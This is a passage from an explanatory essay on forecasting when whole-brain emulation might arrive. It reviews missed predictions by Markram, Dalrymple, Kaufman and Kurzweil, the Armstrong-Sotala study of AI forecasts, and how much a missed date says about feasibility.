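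An emulation date that depends on AI also inherits all the uncertainty about AI. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2035. If it does, and emulation is feasible, there is a 50 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2045. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent. The chance of emulation by 2045, given that it is feasible, is then

**0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%**

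If P(feasible) is 60 per cent, this falls to 16.5 per cent. Raising the chance of AGI by 2035 from 50 to 80 per cent increases the result to about 25 per cent, even with no new knowledge about brains. But the result cannot exceed 60 per cent, however early AGI arrives.

Capable AI might also make people less interested in building an emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an emulated expert would cost about $40,000 an hour, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the living one. An AI system that does the same work would cost far less. Neuroscientists might still want an emulation for research, and some people would pay a great deal for a chance to outlive their bodies. But if they are the only customers, funding for tens of thousands of microscopes may come long after researchers are able to use them.

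## How have earlier predictions turned out?

Some of the dates that people have given for emulation have already passed, so we can check them and ask what went wrong.

### A human brain by 2019

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate a human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes another version from that year, in which Markram said it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years". The first part of that statement is the weakest of the five claims about possibility, and the second part is the strongest.

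Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which began in 2005. By 2009 his team had modelled about 10,000 neurons from one column of rat cortex. By his account, each neuron needed about as much computing power as a laptop, so the team used an IBM supercomputer with 10,000 processors. Simulating 86 billion neurons in the same way would take 8.6 million such supercomputers. Reaching that much computing power would take 23 doublings, or about 35 years if it doubles every 18 months.

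At Markram's level of detail, a lack of computing power would have been enough to make him miss the date. But more computing power would not have saved the project. Schons reports that researchers have since run a human-scale model with much simpler neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real-time speed. The researchers still had no map of a human brain's wiring to put in it.

Blue Brain also lacked the data to tell whether its model was right. The director of the documentary *In Silico*, who filmed the project for ten years, describes the problem in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*. Neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked the director to suppose the simulated activity had looked different, and said, "How would you know that that was wrong or right?" The director didn't know, and Seung asked how anybody would.

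### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's next, larger venture, the Human Brain Project, as one of its two flagship research programmes. The planned funding was €1 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

The project's organisation failed first. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the cognitive neuroscience research, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and eventually more than 800 had signed. In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the committee. That June, the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) described the programme as turning into an information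 hub, with tools and models for other neuroscientists.

When the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, nobody in it had simulated a whole human brain. Its researchers had built a model of one part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They had also produced more than 3,000 publications and an atlas of about 200 brain regions, and started a clinical trial with 356 patients to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. Much of this is available through EBRAINS, a shared online platform.

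Opinions of the result differ sharply. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the project, told the magazine, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praised the project highly in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission. They found that the project had exceeded nine of 15 performance targets, especially those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it.

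The two verdicts are compatible because they are about different things. Pipa and colleagues give the project's objective as building digital infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data. A simulated human brain is not part of it, so the review did not need to mention that none was built. This is a fair way to judge a research platform, but someone who checked old forecasts against official evaluations could easily miss the failure.

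### A worm by 2021

In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2011) estimated a date for human emulation from progress on the worm *C. elegans*. He thought that people would probably have a simulation of the worm in about ten years. Researchers had already been trying for at least 15 years, so the worm would have taken 25 in all. Kaufman guessed that emulating a human would need a hundred times as much discovery and innovation as the worm, which gives 2,500 years. He reduced this to 250 because success with the worm might attract ten times the effort. He concluded that no human was likely to be uploaded this century.

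He had first written "probably hundreds of years", but softened it after hearing from researchers working on the worm. One of them, David Dalrymple at MIT, planned to switch neurons on and off with light thousands of times and record how the others responded. Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. Asked for probabilities, he gave 76 per cent for a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020.

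Neither forecast came true, and even today's best worm models omit neurons or guess most of their properties. Dalrymple left the project in 2012. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) recounts that he later wrote that with a million dollars of seed money he wouldn't have had to cancel it when he did. OpenWorm, the other project that had made Kaufman hopeful, was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to its goal in 2015, by its coordinator's estimate.

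Both forecasts were wrong about how soon anyone could collect the data. Computing power was never the problem, since the worm has only 302 neurons. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), Kaufman explained that nobody had worked out how to measure the strengths of the connections between neurons in a real worm, so modellers searched for values that made a virtual worm move plausibly. Asterisk's *We Can Must and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* adds that the standard way to measure a neuron's electrical properties worked on only about three neurons at a time, and that better tools either didn't exist in 2013 or weren't ready for practical use.

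Kaufman could have foreseen this, because his own 2011 post contains a warning from David Hall, one of the scientists behind the original wiring data. Kenneth Hayworth, who now runs the memory-decoding prize, had passed it on. Hall thought biologists knew so little about how the worm's neurons and synapses function that nobody should spend time simulating it from the existing data. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm disagreed, because building a model shows which measurements are missing. That is a good reason to build a model, but Hall's point was a better guide to when one would work.

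In 2021 Kaufman acknowledged that the worm emulation was nowhere near on track. Asked whether a convincing worm in 2042 would make him more hopeful about uploading humans, he said he would still expect a human upload to be at least 58 years away, because needing more than 40 years for a worm would be bad news.

The person who asked thought that this kind of extrapolation was unsound when the tools don't exist yet. In 1930, someone could have noted that biologists had sequenced no genes in the previous decade and concluded that the human genome was centuries away. Biologists finished it in 2003. Kaufman expected worm emulation too soon, but human emulation may still arrive earlier than he predicted.

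### Kurzweil's timetable

Dalrymple explained his "ridiculously near-future dates" by calling himself "a disciple of Kurzweil". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted successful uploading for around the end of the 2030s. That date is still ahead, but some of the steps towards it are due, and Rathi (2022) checks them in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

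Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what every brain region does, and he expected hardware of that speed by 2020. By 2021 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was nearly 50 times faster than that, so his hardware prediction came true. However, the roadmap's estimate of the speed needed to model the electrical state inside neurons is a million times higher than Kurzweil's figure.

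He also expected nanobots, robots with a radius of 7 or 8 micrometres, to be able to scan living brains from the inside in the 2020s. With three years of the decade left, no such robots exist. Rathi thought they might arrive by the early 2030s, because doctors were already using nanotechnology in medical imaging. That seems a weak reason, since a particle that makes tissue show up in a scan does not have to steer, record or transmit anything.

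Kurzweil was right where his forecast extended a long trend, but he looks likely to be wrong where it depended on an invention, nanobots that could scan the brain. Neither result is much evidence about whether emulation is possible, because scanning a brain does not have to involve nanobots.

### When experts were too pessimistic

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". His reason was that physicists split nuclei by firing particles at them, and almost all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way round this problem, a chain reaction in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. A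 team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942.

Wilbur Wright was further off in a prediction about his own work. In 1901 the Wright brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur recounted this in a 1908 speech and added that he had avoided predictions ever since.

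In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The specialists' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

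The institute compared the tournament's early forecasts with what happened and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as making hydrogen with renewable electricity. These results cover only about three years of a tournament with questions that run to 2100, so they are a weak test of long-range forecasting. They do suggest that good forecasters have no general tendency to predict progress too early or too late.

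### A study of AI predictions and its correction

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes, covers AI in general. It used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two predictions were common. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions were within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is evidence against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

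Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but this turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Kurzweil and several others were therefore in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

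Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the people who had chosen to work on general AI were the most likely to think it was close. The same may be true of emulation, where the most optimistic recent predictions come from people who build or promote the models.

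AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions with the same median date, 2030. It is too soon to call these predictions a collective failure, because 2030 hasn't come yet and forecasters have recently moved their dates for general AI earlier. In 2012, the predictions looked like wishful thinking to many readers.

### Grind and insight

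Armstrong and Sotala also explain why some forecasts should do better than others. They separate "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes unexpected new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, are often late but seldom absurdly late. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, but thought any estimate would need very large error bars.

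If we have no reason to think that we are at a special point in the time a problem stays unsolved, then a problem that was 153 years old in 2012 had a one-in-four chance of being solved within the next 51 years, and a one-in-four chance of remaining unsolved for more than 459 years.

Armstrong and Sotala thought whole-brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which someone had made a convincing case that only grind was left, not new insight. I think the worm C. elegans counts against this. Most of the obvious grind was over once researchers had its wiring diagram, but they still had to find out how its neurons behave, and that needed instruments that others had yet to invent. Emulating a human brain still needs the same kind of insight.

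### Which predictions do we remember?

In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Seung called Markram's promise "a sound bite that traveled around the world". Well-known forecasts are unusually bold because neuroscientists who said in 2009 that they had no idea when anyone would simulate a human brain did not get the same attention.

AI Impacts found some evidence of this when it compared the public statements in its dataset with surveys of similar people. The surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later. The pattern may be old. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes the computer scientist Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers, who were apparently more pessimistic than the people behind the six earliest public statements in the dataset.

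Funding can have a similar effect. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the Human Brain Project would have been funded "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". If funders reward early dates, they will hear earlier dates than most researchers believe.

The well-known examples of overly pessimistic predictions are also a biased sample. People repeat the Rutherford and Wright stories because both men were so wrong. Plenty of other experts must have said something was far off and been right, but people rarely tell stories about them. So we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often experts' predictions are too early or too late.

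### What does a missed date tell us about feasibility?

Usually very little. As an invented example, suppose that someone thinks emulating a worm is 60 per cent likely to be feasible, and that a hopeful researcher's deadline has a 10 per cent chance of being met if it is. The deadline passes without a worm. The probability that it is feasible is now

**0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 57%**

The probability that a worm can be emulated has barely moved, because the researcher would probably have missed the deadline even if emulation is possible. If the chance of success had been 99.8 per cent, Dalrymple's figure for 2020, the same calculation would put that probability at 0.3 per cent, and the failure would be close to proof that nobody can emulate a worm. Hardly anyone drew that conclusion in 2020, presumably because they had never believed his figure.

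A missed date is more informative when the forecaster had the data, the money and a method that already worked on something similar. Markram and Dalrymple each lacked at least one of these, so their failures are good evidence against their timetables but weak evidence about whether brains can be emulated.

Predictions can also be too late. Doubling every predicted wait would have improved Markram's forecast but worsened Wilbur Wright's, which was already far too long. Wide ranges are therefore better than single dates. The tournament's superforecasters expected the Olympiad result in 13 years and it took three, an error of about a factor of four. If errors of that size are common in either direction, "thirty years" should mean something like 8 to 120. That is only a rough guide, because it comes from a few cases that are memorable for their large errors. Still, half the successful runs behind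 Sandberg's median of 2064 fall between 39 and 66 years after he published it, which seems too narrow a range for a technology that still needs discoveries.
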